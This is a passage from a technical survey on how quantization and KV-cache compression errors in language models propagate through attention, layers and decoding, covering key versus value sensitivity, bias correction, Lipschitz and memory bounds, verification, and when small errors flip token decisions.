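| 300 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 27 | about 230 | 42% |

When attention is concentrated on one token, a key error that gives another token the highest score makes the head output that other token's value vector. D'Alberto simulated keys that lay in a 128-dimensional subspace of the full 1,024 dimensions, which produced very concentrated attention. After random rotation, the individual coordinates followed the bell curve that TurboQuant's rounding values are designed for. But the KL divergence between the original and compressed attention weights was on the order of 1 to 10. (This divergence compares weights over earlier tokens, not probabilities of next words.)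 Rotation preserves inner products, so it can't make the attention less concentrated. D'Alberto recommends judging cache compression by its worst KL divergence, since rare failures hardly affect the average.

### Errors in values

The output of an attention head is o = Σ wᵢvᵢ, so errors uᵢ in the value vectors add Σ wᵢuᵢ to it. The weights sum to one, so the output error is never longer than the longest uᵢ. If 100 tokens share the weight equally and their errors are independent with mean zero, the typical output error is a tenth as long as a single value error. If one token has all the weight, the output error equals that token's value error.

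D'Alberto argues that key errors don't average out at all, because the softmax picks a winner. That is too strong when the errors are small. To first order, score errors change the output by

Σ wᵢeᵢ(vᵢ − o)

which is also linear, and independent errors partly cancel in it too. The exponential only dominates once score errors approach 1. From there on, the damage depends on how different the tokens' value vectors are, and a moderate key error can replace one value vector with an unrelated one. No value error of moderate size can do that.

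Measurements on real models mostly agree that keys are more sensitive to compression than values. *KVarN* (2026) reports that when KIVI compressed the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, more than 98% of the largest 5% of errors were in the keys. *TurboAngle* (2026), which stores each vector's length separately from its direction, finds that rounding the lengths of keys does 10 to 20 times as much harm as rounding those of values. Eight bits per length were enough for both on most models. Four bits still worked for values, but were catastrophic for keys on five of seven models. An error in a key's length multiplies its score by a constant, so the tokens with the largest scores get the largest errors.

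Keys may be more sensitive than values to an error of a given size and still be easier to compress, so they don't always need more bits. In *KV-COBRA*, Ha, Lee and Jeon (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed bit budget between keys and values. On Llama 3.1 8B with five bits per pair of coordinates, perplexity was 14.6 with one bit for keys and four for values, and 491 with three for keys and two for values, compared with 5.7 at full precision. Their method concentrates the key bits on the attention heads and directions that matter most, which works because most of the variation in keys lies in a few directions. Values vary more evenly, so choosing among directions helps less.

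### Is it worth removing the bias?

Whether the QJL correction is worth its one bit per coordinate for keys depends on what the bias does to the softmax.

The plain version makes inner products too small by a fixed percentage on average. Because each of its rounding values is the mean of the coordinates that round to it, this percentage equals the squared error for a unit vector, which is 11.7% at two bits, 3.5% at three and 0.95% at four. Multiplying all scores by 0.965, the average effect at three bits, makes the attention weights slightly more even but doesn't change their order. Noise does change the order, and the QJL correction adds noise. D'Alberto calculates that moving a bit from rounding to QJL multiplies the variance of the inner-product error by 2π, or about 6.3, assuming each bit of rounding cuts the squared error to a quarter. With the recomputed errors at two to four bits,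 the factor is 4.9 to 5.7.

In some uses the bias matters more. When Zandieh and colleagues estimated inner products between text embeddings, the bias-corrected version was more accurate at low bit-widths and the uncorrected one was more accurate at higher bit-widths.

D'Alberto tested the trade-off on synthetic vectors, using three schemes with the same number of bits. The first rounds keys and values without rotation, the second rotates both and applies QJL only to the values, and the third also applies QJL to the keys. At four bits on heavy-tailed keys, applying QJL to the keys raised the median KL divergence of the attention weights from 0.167 to 0.377. The share of the five most-attended tokens that stayed in the top five fell from 83% to 79%.

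The paper also concludes that QJL on keys gives a worse KL divergence at every bit-width, even where it makes the keys more accurate. Its own results for heavy-tailed keys contradict this. The divergence was lower with QJL than without it at two, three, five and seven bits (0.318 against 0.905 at two bits, for example) and higher only at four and six. At each of these bit-widths, the scheme with the smaller overall geometric error also had the lower divergence.

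There are other reasons to be cautious about D'Alberto's results. With QJL on the keys, adding a third bit raised the divergence from 0.318 to 0.453, which is hard to explain except as an implementation flaw. The plain 4-bit keys had a cosine distance of 0.027 from the originals, while Boss and colleagues measured 0.0046 for plain TurboQuant. D'Alberto also writes that TurboQuant uses QJL on values only, but Zandieh and colleagues describe no such restriction and do not specify which version they used for keys or for values in their cache experiments. AMD notes that some implementations drop QJL, but this is not independent confirmation, because D'Alberto works at AMD and the company cites his conclusions in support.

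The evidence from a real model looks more dramatic. Domb and colleagues reprint a comparison that Boss and colleagues made on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The runs differ only in how they compress the keys. All keep the most recent 32 tokens, and the keys of the first and last layers, at 16 bits. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 10.03 at full precision.

| Bits | Plain TurboQuant | TurboQuant with QJL |
|---|---|---|
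| 4 | 10.34 (+3.1%) | 10.84 (+8.0%) |
| 3 | 10.90 (+8.6%) | 15.09 (+50.4%) |
| 2 | 16.35 (+63%) | 87.49 (+772%) |

The unbiased QJL version does much worse than the plain version at the same number of bits, seemingly because it uses one bit to store signs and so has one fewer for rounding. At four bits, its perplexity is almost that of the plain version at three, and at three bits it is close to the plain version at two. The stored signs seem to have made no difference. Adding a QJL bit to OCTOPUS's usual ones also had almost no effect on perplexity, which stayed at 10.306 at four bits and moved from 13.517 to 13.511 at two, although in simulation the extra bit cut the inner-product error by a quarter.

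The signs probably never entered the attention scores in these runs. Boss and colleagues recommend the QJL version only for systems with special attention code that uses the signs. The table therefore shows that rounding with one bit fewer does a lot of harm at low bit-widths. It provides little evidence about whether unbiased scores are better or worse than biased ones.

Domb and colleagues ran a better test of bias. They compressed the cache of Llama 3.1 8B to two bits with and without subtractive dither, which adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts it afterwards. This makes the error average to zero for every vector. Dither lowered perplexity from 10.09 to 9.62, compared with 7.16 at full precision. An extra random rotation, which leaves some bias in each vector, did slightly better at 9.56, and adding dither to the rotation raised perplexity slightly to 9.69. At four bits,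 all the variants were within 0.014 of one another. Removing the bias can help at very low bit-widths, but it isn't necessary for good results.

### Which errors the queries pick up

An error in a stored key changes the attention score only to the extent that the query has a component in the direction of the error. Ha and colleagues use this to bound the KL divergence between the attention weights before compression, p, and after it, p̃. They assume that key errors have mean zero, are independent of the query, and are uncorrelated across directions. They also assume that the error variance in each direction i is q(b)σ²_K,i, where σ²_K,i is the variance of the keys in that direction and q(b) = 4⁻ᵇ/12 at b bits.

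For small score errors Δs, the divergence is approximately ½ΔsᵀFΔs, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. No eigenvalue of F exceeds ½, so this is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared score errors. Each score error adds up contributions from all directions, and its expected square is (1/d)·Σᵢ σ²_Q,i·σ²_K,i·q(b), where σ²_Q,i is the average squared component of the queries in direction i. For T tokens this gives

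E[KL(p‖p̃)] ≤ (T/4d)·Σᵢ σ²_Q,i·σ²_K,i·q(b)

Suppose the keys have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, while the queries have variance 0.01 in the first direction and 4 in the second. A compressor that minimizes the squared error of the keys will protect the first direction. But the bound gives the first direction a weight of 1 (100 × 0.01) and the second a weight of 4 (1 × 4), so the compressor should protect the second. TurboQuant's bound doesn't show which direction matters more because it contains no information about typical queries.

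As a limit on the actual divergence, the formula is nearly useless for long texts. It leaves out the higher-order terms of the approximation, and Ha and colleagues use it only to rank directions. It also grows with the number of tokens, and most of that growth comes from the eigenvalue step. If the score errors are independent with equal variance σ², the expected value of ½ΔsᵀFΔs is exactly

½σ²(1 − Σₜ pₜ²)

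which never exceeds σ²/2. With σ = 0.33 and 100,000 tokens, that is at most 0.054, while the published bound gives about 2,700. The exact expression is also close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight, so concentrated attention is robust to small errors, even though large ones can redirect it completely.

The formula has a mixed record when used for ranking. Ha and colleagues compressed only the keys, to one bit per coordinate, and compared weighting directions by both queries and keys with weighting them by keys alone. Including queries lowered average perplexity from 24.8 to 20.3 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.2 to 15.9 on Mistral 7B, but raised it from 13.0 to 13.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. At half a bit, it made Llama and Qwen worse and barely changed Mistral. At two bits and above, they found no difference beyond noise between the two weightings.

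## Can error bounds be carried through all the layers to the output?

To turn a distortion bound into a guarantee about the output, one could work out how much each layer can enlarge an error and multiply the factors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, set out the mathematics. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants.

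If each of 32 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, an error in the first layer's input can grow by a factor of up to 1.5³², or about 430,000. A compressed cache adds a new error at every layer. If each new error has length δ, the bound on the final error is about 860,000·δ. With a constant of 1, the bound would be 32·δ.

A bound of that size doesn't rule out any possible error. Most models rescale the last internal state to a nearly fixed length before computing the logits, so two rescaled states can't be more than about twice that length apart anyway.

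### What each part of a layer contributes

Multiplication by a fixed matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½. This is the same ½ that bounded the eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ for a single attention operation.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose three tokens have one-dimensional states of 0, 100 and −100, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The token at 0 gives every token a score of 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. If its state moves to 0.01, the scores become roughly 0, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 57.5, a change 5,750 times as large as the change in its state. In the general proof, the growth rate contains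 the variance of the tokens' states, which has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that uses distances instead of inner products and does have a Lipschitz constant, but the language models discussed here don't use it.

Real inputs are not arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that all known bounds assume inputs of limited size, and that this is a mild assumption because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. The resulting constants are still enormous. For N tokens whose states have length at most R, Yudin and colleagues improve a 2024 result by Castin and colleagues to

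‖W_V‖·√N·(1 + 2R²‖A‖)

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values, A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d, and the norms are largest singular values. The formula is for attention in which every token can see every other, as in image models. Many models rescale each state before attention to a length of about the square root of its dimension, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. With 1,000 tokens and both matrix norms equal to 1, the bound for a single attention head is then about 260,000.

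Normalization makes a finite bound possible, but it also adds a factor to the bound, because scaling short states up to the standard length scales up their errors too. If a state has a hundredth of the standard length, its absolute error grows a hundredfold. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this only caps the factor at a high value.

Residual connections make the product larger because each layer adds its update to the existing state. If the update has constant K, the layer's constant can be as large as 1 + K. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that even an update with a constant of 1 can double the bound at every layer. Over 32 such updates, the bound can grow by a factor of about 4.3 billion.

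### Tighter bounds

A local bound limits how sensitive a function is near one input, and it can be much smaller than a global bound. Yudin and colleagues derived a local bound for attention that depends on the attention weights. It relies mainly on a limit on the sensitivity of softmax, p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. When two tokens share the weight equally, the limit is 0.5. When one token has a weight of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the limit is about 0.02.

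In tests on ViT-L, an image model, this limit exceeded the true sensitivity of softmax by 3.5% on average. An earlier formula was 85% too high, and a bound from a standard theorem on eigenvalues was about 21 times the true value. The resulting bound for whole attention heads was also tighter than earlier ones on sequences of 196 tokens. But it still multiplies several matrix norms, and in the worst case it grows faster with the length of the text than the formula above. It has to be recomputed for every input, and it covers only one attention operation, so a guarantee for the whole model would again require multiplying bounds across layers.

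Newhouse and colleagues instead trained transformers to have a limited Lipschitz constant. They removed normalization, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, divided attention scores by d instead of √d, and capped the weight matrices after every training step. On Shakespeare's text, a small model with a constant below 2 predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10, trained on text from the internet, predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the caps until the bound on the constant reached 10²⁶⁴.

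That figure is a calculated upper limit, and the true constant may be far smaller. The largest number inside the model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. Computing the exact constant is impractical because the problem is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks.

### How errors really grow with depth

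An error grows by the full product of the layers' Lipschitz constants only if, at every layer, it points in the direction that layer enlarges most. Rounding errors spread over many directions, so they usually grow less. For example, a linear map on 4,096 dimensions that stretches one direction by 10 and halves all the others has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but it typically shrinks an error in a random direction to 0.52 times its original length.

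New errors also partly cancel. If 32 layers add independent errors of equal length, the total is typically √32, or about 5.7, times as long as a single error, compared with 32 times if they all point the same way. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) gives this as a reason to worry about systematic bias, such as the distortion caused when an outlier stretches the quantization scale. This calculation leaves out how each layer changes the error it receives.

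Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured that part too. They rounded the weights of five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to three bits. Let Rₗ be the squared error of the internal state entering layer l, divided by the squared length of the original state. Growth from layer to layer closely followed

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗ·Rₗ + Qₗ

Qₗ is the new error that layer l causes when it receives the correct state. Gₗ is the factor by which the inherited error grows in that layer, measured by feeding the compressed model's state into the original layer. A Gₗ above 1 means that the layer amplifies the error.

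Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth. In the middle layers of the small models, Gₗ stayed above 1. In the larger models, it was mostly about 1 or slightly below, with a few isolated peaks, so error there did not grow steadily by a factor of 1.5 per layer.

But Gₗ is an average measured on particular text, 128 blocks of 1,024 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Suppose the states of most tokens have a squared error of 1%, but for one token in 10,000 the error is as long as the state. If the states are equally long, the average rises only from 1% to 1.01%. Growth can also differ on other text because the new errors differ. The same 3-bit weights caused larger relative errors on math problems than on Wikipedia, because the errors lined up more closely with the states that math problems produce. Zhou and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to other kinds of compression,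 and they did not compress the cache.

In some models, error grows substantially even on ordinary inputs. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before choosing a token. *LoopQuant* (2026) reports that conventional rounding methods caused error to jump around the start of each new pass in two such models, which were solving math problems with 4-bit weights and internal vectors. After the first pass, the error exceeded 1.2 times the length of the original state.

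### Errors that return through the text

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so errors might also build up from token to token. *WM-Quant* (2026) compares language models with world models, which predict the next state of an environment as a vector. A world model takes that vector as its next input, so the error in each step carries into the next. A language model first converts its final vector into a token. If the compressed copy picks the same token as the original, the next step starts from exactly the same input vector.

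This reset is incomplete when the cache is compressed, because attention for later tokens still uses the rounded keys and values of earlier ones. Unless it changes a token, an error in layer 5's cache can affect layer 5's output for later tokens, and through it the caches of layers 6 and up, but not those of layer 5 or below. The error therefore passes through each layer at most once, however long the text becomes.

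Once the rounding error changes a token, bounds on small errors no longer apply, because the two models continue from different texts and the difference between two tokens' input vectors doesn't depend on the size of the rounding error. Even rare changes can affect most replies. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, only 13% of 200-token replies would be identical. Most replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies differed from the originals' replies, which fits this pattern.

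Some newer models lack even the partial reset. In some layers, they replace the growing cache with a fixed-size matrix, the recurrent state, and update it at every token. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) studies what happens when this matrix is stored with few bits per entry. Rounding errors then carry over from one token to the next within the same layer, and an update smaller than half a rounding step can disappear. The paper derives a formula for the accumulated error by treating rounding errors as independent noise, but in simulations with three to five bits, the actual error was between 0.17 and 2.4 times what independent noise would give. The paper therefore calls its result a heuristic.

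### How much memory a guarantee needs

Lipschitz bounds may fail only because they are loose, and a better proof might do more. For memory, the lower bound that Haris and Onak proved is a limit that no cleverer method can get around. In its general form, for n tokens with keys and values of dimension d, it is on the order of

d·min(n, eᵈ) bits

For d = 128, eᵈ is about 10⁵⁵, so the minimum is always n and the bound is the nd bits mentioned earlier. This bound holds even if every coordinate of the attention output is allowed to be off by, say, 50%.

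The proof uses a known result about communication. Alice has a table of n rows with d bits each. Bob wants to know the bit in row i and column j, but Alice doesn't know i or j. If she can send Bob only one message, it must have on the order of nd bits for him to get the bit right at least two-thirds of the time.

No program can approximate attention with less memory, because Alice could use such a program to send Bob a message shorter than the known minimum. She would feed it n tokens, using the rows of her table as value vectors and a list of nearly orthogonal vectors that Bob also has as keys. She would then send Bob the contents of the program's memory. Bob would enter the query C·kᵢ, where kᵢ is the key for row i and C is a large number. Token i would score close to C and all other tokens much lower, so the output would be almost exactly row i, from which Bob could read his bit. With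 100,000 tokens and inner products of at most 0.1 between different keys, C = 29 leaves about 0.001% of the attention weight for all the other tokens together.

The argument needs n nearly orthogonal keys, so the key dimension d must be at least on the order of log n. Haris and Onak get the keys from a random projection, and with the constants in their lemma, 100,000 tokens would take at least 1,100 dimensions. Real keys often have only 128, but the limit still applies to them. An error-correcting code (a BCH code of length 127) supplies about four million vectors whose inner products are at most 0.26, and the same proof works with those vectors.

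Attention in this hard case is extremely sparse, with almost all the weight on one token, so sparsity alone does not save memory. An algorithm would also have to identify in advance which tokens will matter.

The theorem allows quantization, since storing keys and values at four bits per coordinate takes 8nd bits, but it rules out discarding most old tokens if the method must be accurate on every input. Alice's table can contain any bits, so no method can shorten every possible table. Keys and values from ordinary text are more regular, and Haris and Onak leave open whether less memory would be enough for them on average. The theorem concerns a single attention operation, so memory of order nd does not guarantee that the model's output stays the same.

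### Proving it for one network at a time

Formal verification tries to prove a limit on how much the outputs of one specific network and its quantized copy can differ over a whole region of inputs. If no output differs by more than τ, any decision with a margin above 2τ stays the same, as *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows for pruned networks.

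In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) work layer by layer, computing an interval that must contain the difference between the two networks at each neuron. If the final interval is too wide, they hand the problem to an optimization solver that can settle it exactly, given enough time. Their largest network recognizes handwritten digits. It has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, no attention, and about four million parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as an eight-billion-parameter language model. They took 30 images, allowed small changes to every pixel, and tried to prove five error limits for each image.

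| Bits | Accuracy (97.97% before compression) | Limits proved by the interval method | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.71% | 1 of 150 | 310 seconds |
| 6 | 98.05% | 22 of 150 | 280 seconds |

The 4-bit copy was nearly as accurate as the original, but the interval method could prove almost nothing about it. The intervals widen at every layer, much as Lipschitz products do, so a limit that the method fails to prove may still be true. *MUC-G4* (2025) saves work by reusing parts of a proof about the original network for its compressed copy. Many of these parts remain valid after quantization, but the paper concedes that the method's overall running time may be unsatisfactory.

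A model's size alone does not rule out a proof about its output. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) proves that two programs for the same language model compute the same function, for models with up to 12 billion parameters, in at most 350 seconds. The proof only has to match the programs' operations, because the programs are equivalent. A quantized copy computes a different function from the original, so a proof has to bound how much their outputs differ.

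In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) certify that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region, instead of on all of them. They argue that requiring the bound to hold for every input rejects a good copy because of a single rare input, and can't distinguish a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. They tested the method on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition. In a language model, refusals are rare enough that a copy could lose all of them and still meet a high γ. The share also refers to inputs drawn at random from a small region around one example, which poorly represent the prompts people write.

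## When does a small error change a decision?

Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so this last step is much easier to analyze than the layers before it. The decision margin is the difference between the two largest logits. If compression changes each logit by at most η, a margin above 2η guarantees the same choice, as in formal verification, because the top token's logit can fall by at most η and the runner-up's can rise by at most η. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) states this condition for image classifiers, and *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) proves it for quantized classifiers generally.

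A bound on the error in each logit guarantees that the top token stays the same only if its lead is more than twice the bound. Suppose a token leads by 0.4. If compression lowers its logit by 0.25 and raises the runner-up's by 0.25, the runner-up then leads by 0.1, even though each error is smaller than the original lead. If both logits fall by 0.25, the lead is still 0.4.

So a margin below 2η makes a flip possible but not certain, and a large error can be harmless if all the logits share it. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) uses this when rounding a model's final matrix. Shifting the weights before rounding increased a Phi model's total logit error but lowered the KL divergence of its output, because softmax cancels the part of the error common to the whole vocabulary.

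### Rare changes in long replies

Even if each token independently had a 0.5% chance of changing, half the rate in the earlier example, 72% of 256-token replies would differ in at least one token. Real changes cluster at uncertain positions, so this is only a rough estimate.

The wording of a response can change without changing its judged label. For example, "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" are both refusals. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the wording changed far more often than the label.

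Some single-token changes alter the rest of a reply. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that quantization makes reasoning models write longer chains of thought and make more errors from overthinking. Where the model is uncertain, noise can change the next token to "Wait" or "But", and the model then starts a new line of reasoning instead of finishing the current one. Penalizing such words shortened the chains of thought and reduced the overthinking errors.

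### Close calls and large errors

The 2η condition needs a limit on the largest logit error, and multiplying bounds across layers gives no useful one. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, prove a bound that uses probabilities instead. In vector search, a program looks for the stored vectors nearest to a query, and it does so by comparing distances. Let Γ be the exact margin of a comparison and R the error that quantization adds to the difference between the two distances, in the same units. For every threshold τ above zero,

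P(flip) ≤ P(Γ ≤ τ) + P(|R| ≥ τ)

The first term counts every comparison with a margin of at most τ, whether or not it flips. A comparison with a larger margin can flip only if the error exceeds τ, and the second term counts all errors of that size. The bound therefore holds however the errors are distributed and whether or not they depend on the margins.

The same bound applies to the choice of a token, with R as the change in the logit margin. Suppose R is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and τ is 0.3. About 0.3% of errors are at least that large. If 3% of the model's decisions have margins of 0.3 or less, the limit on the share of all decisions that flip is the sum of the two percentages, about 3.3%. With the same compressor and errors, the limit rises to about 60.3% on a set of prompts close to the decision boundary, where 60% of the margins are that small.

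A distortion bound can limit only the second term, and only if someone can use it to bound the change in the logits. The first term depends on the model and the prompts.

Even the second term depends on more than the average squared error. Xiao and Cao simulated two kinds of error on the same 500,000 comparisons. In both cases, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the exact scores. One kind had a mean squared error of 0.0251 and flipped 5.09% of decisions. The other had a lower mean squared error, 0.0170, but flipped 10.00% because its errors were concentrated near the decision boundary.

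### When rotation improves distances but adds flips

Xiao and Cao also found this kind of reversal in real data. They rounded 768-dimensional text embeddings from the company Cohere to two bits per coordinate, with and without rotating them first. For each of 160 queries, they compared the nearest neighbor with 31 other nearby vectors. Rotation made the quantized distances follow the exact ones more closely, but the comparisons were wrong about 50% more often.

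| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of quantized and exact distances | 0.747 | 0.907 |
| Nearest-neighbor comparisons that flip | 5.83% | 8.81% |
| Correlation between the two distance errors in a comparison | 0.870 | 0.435 |
| Reduction in error variance from shared errors | 7.42 times | 1.77 times |
| Average error, in standard deviations (scale fitted to comparisons) | −0.29 | −0.52 |
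| Average error, in standard deviations (scale fitted to distances) | +0.66 | −0.32 |

A rotation preserves every exact distance, so the margins stayed the same and only the errors can explain the extra flips. Both distances in a comparison are measured from the same query, and if rounding makes both too long by the same amount, the error cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. Without rotation, this cancellation cut the variance of the comparison error to less than a seventh of what independent errors would give, but with rotation it cut the variance by less than half. Rotation made the individual distances more accurate, but it also removed much of the shared error, which had been cancelling anyway.

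Lost cancellation is only part of the explanation. Quantized distances have their own units, so Xiao and Cao had to fit a scale before they could measure errors. The variance of those errors depends on the fit. With the scale fitted to comparisons, rotation raised the variance of the comparison error by 23% on the fitting queries but by only 2% on the held-out ones. With the scale fitted to single distances, the variance fell by 60%. The average error is more informative here because rotation moved it in the negative direction under both fits. A negative average means that errors tend to favor the wrong vector. Xiao and Cao conclude that bias, scale and margins have to be considered together.

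In other tests, rotation reduced flips or left them about the same. On GIST, a set of image descriptors whose coordinates almost never change sign, it cut two-bit flips from 35.83% to 9.33%. With larger candidate sets from the Cohere data, it left ranking flips at about 4.5%. It also reduced flips in pruning decisions, which determine the links of the search graph, from 10.25% to 6.93%. These percentages don't transfer to a KV cache, because these codes round both the query and the stored vectors, while QJL keeps the query at full precision. But attention also depends on differences between scores, so the accuracy of single scores can be misleading there too.

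Xiao and Cao checked which measurements on calibration data predicted flips on new data across 24 combinations of data and code. A risk score computed from the two terms of their bound had a rank correlation of 0.97 with ranking flips and 0.99 with pruning flips. The correlations for the mean squared error of the distances were 0.18 and 0.45. The risk score orders codes well but is a loose limit on the flip rate, exceeding the actual rate by 24 to 25 percentage points on average.

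### Margins and noise in language models

A common model treats the change in a margin as Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A decision with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), which is 50% at a tie, 16% at a margin of one σ and 2.3% at two.

This simple model fits several kinds of language model well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested it on reward models, which score replies and are used to train chat models. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. Quantizing one reward model to 4 bits changed 2.68% of its decisions but lowered its accuracy by only 0.34 points. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in many tokens at once, with weights and internal vectors quantized to 4 bits. Among token choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and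 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected when noise with no preferred direction acts on a near tie.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured flips in 802 altered copies of 19 open models, including some with quantized caches. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If the top token leads by 0.2 in probability, a flip to another token requires a total variation of at least 0.1. Averaged over many tokens, the flip rate was about equal to the total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

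KL divergence tracks flips less directly. If every logit moves by an amount proportional to ε, margins also move in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε². The number of flips therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halves the flips. The ratio of flips to this square root also varied fourfold across models and texts, mostly because reports average KL divergence over tokens before the square root is taken.

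Each extra bit cuts the distortion, measured as squared error, to a quarter, which halves σ. As long as σ is small compared with the spread of the margins, this should roughly halve the number of flips. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, observed about this rate in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that assigns a probability to each of several options for a question. When they rounded its weights in groups of 32, 5.4% of its decisions changed at four bits, 2.9% at five and 1.5% at six.

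Noise with mean zero can still move a rate in one direction. Suppose a model declines 950 of 1,000 requests and complies with 50, and noise flips 4% of each group. Then 38 refusals become compliance and 2 compliant replies become refusals, so the number of compliant replies rises from 50 to 86. *QuantiBias* (2026) derives this effect for models that endorse or decline biased statements. If most margins lie on the declining side, lower precision can only raise the endorsement rate or leave it unchanged.

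Using a single σ for every input is a simplification. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text and found that the errors of the two methods in a pair had an average correlation of 0.82. Some inputs are evidently hard for almost any method, and these inputs need a larger margin than the average σ implies.

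### Do margins shrink?

Khan and Tiwari report that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose that quantization changes a margin m to about c·m + b, where c is usually below 1. Under this proposal, this linear relationship predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive c is still positive. A flip requires a negative offset b or noise around the line, though shrinkage makes it easier for either to cause one. Khan and Tiwari fitted such lines to Laya's margins.

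| Change to the model | Slope c | Offset b | Standard deviation around the line | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit weights | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |
| Top 8 of 28 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% |

Rounding barely shrank the margins. It shifted them down and added noise, and the fitted line predicted the flip rate on held-out questions to within 1.3 percentage points. Removing eight layers shrank the margins to about a ninth of their original size but changed fewer decisions than 4-bit rounding did. The line describes layer removal poorly, predicting 11.6% flips for the model with layers removed when the actual rate was 2.4%. Total variation also fails for that model, because removing layers changes the probabilities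 a lot but mostly preserves their order.

Laya is one small model, and the questions in this test were synthetic. In Felicio's language models, the margins of close calls fell about as often as they rose (the median share that fell was 50.4%), so a downward offset is not a general effect of compression. Khan and Tiwari's best-supported result is that flips occur at small margins. Under 4-bit rounding, the original model's margin predicted which decisions would flip with an AUROC of 0.91. Kiselev found a similar pattern in an image classifier. With 6-bit weights, the classifier changed 5.3% of all its decisions and 24.5% of those with low margins, while its accuracy fell by 0.29 points. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) report that uncertain replies to questions about social bias were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

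### Where small-error theories fail

Many of these models rely on approximations for small errors, such as the quadratic formula for KL divergence that Ha and colleagues used for attention scores. A formula of the same form relates changes in a model's weights to changes in its output distribution. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) describes several ways this approximation can fail. A few rare sequences can dominate the average, so a sample without them gives too low an estimate. The errors can also be too large for a quadratic formula. If rounding errors push the output in the same direction instead of partly canceling, an estimate that treats their signs as unrelated is too low by a factor that remains even as the errors become tiny.

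In Felicio's measurements, decision flips grew with the square root of the KL divergence up to a divergence of about 0.25, a range that covers most of the 4-bit copies. Above that, they grew faster. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of the decisions flipped, and no formula for small errors could be expected to work.

A theory can also predict the wrong quantity. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops a first-order theory of how much noise a network tolerates at each depth, but it defines tolerance by test accuracy. Accuracy can stay level while decisions change, if as many become right as become wrong. In *HiFA4*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the attention of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit numbers. Direct rounding lowered average accuracy over their benchmarks by only 1.12 points, but it changed 16.3% of the answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general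 knowledge. Their improved method reduced the average accuracy loss only to 0.70 points, but it halved the share of changed MMLU answers to 8.2%.

### Flips without compression

Ordinary computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. But adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. So a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change when a server processes a different number of requests together.

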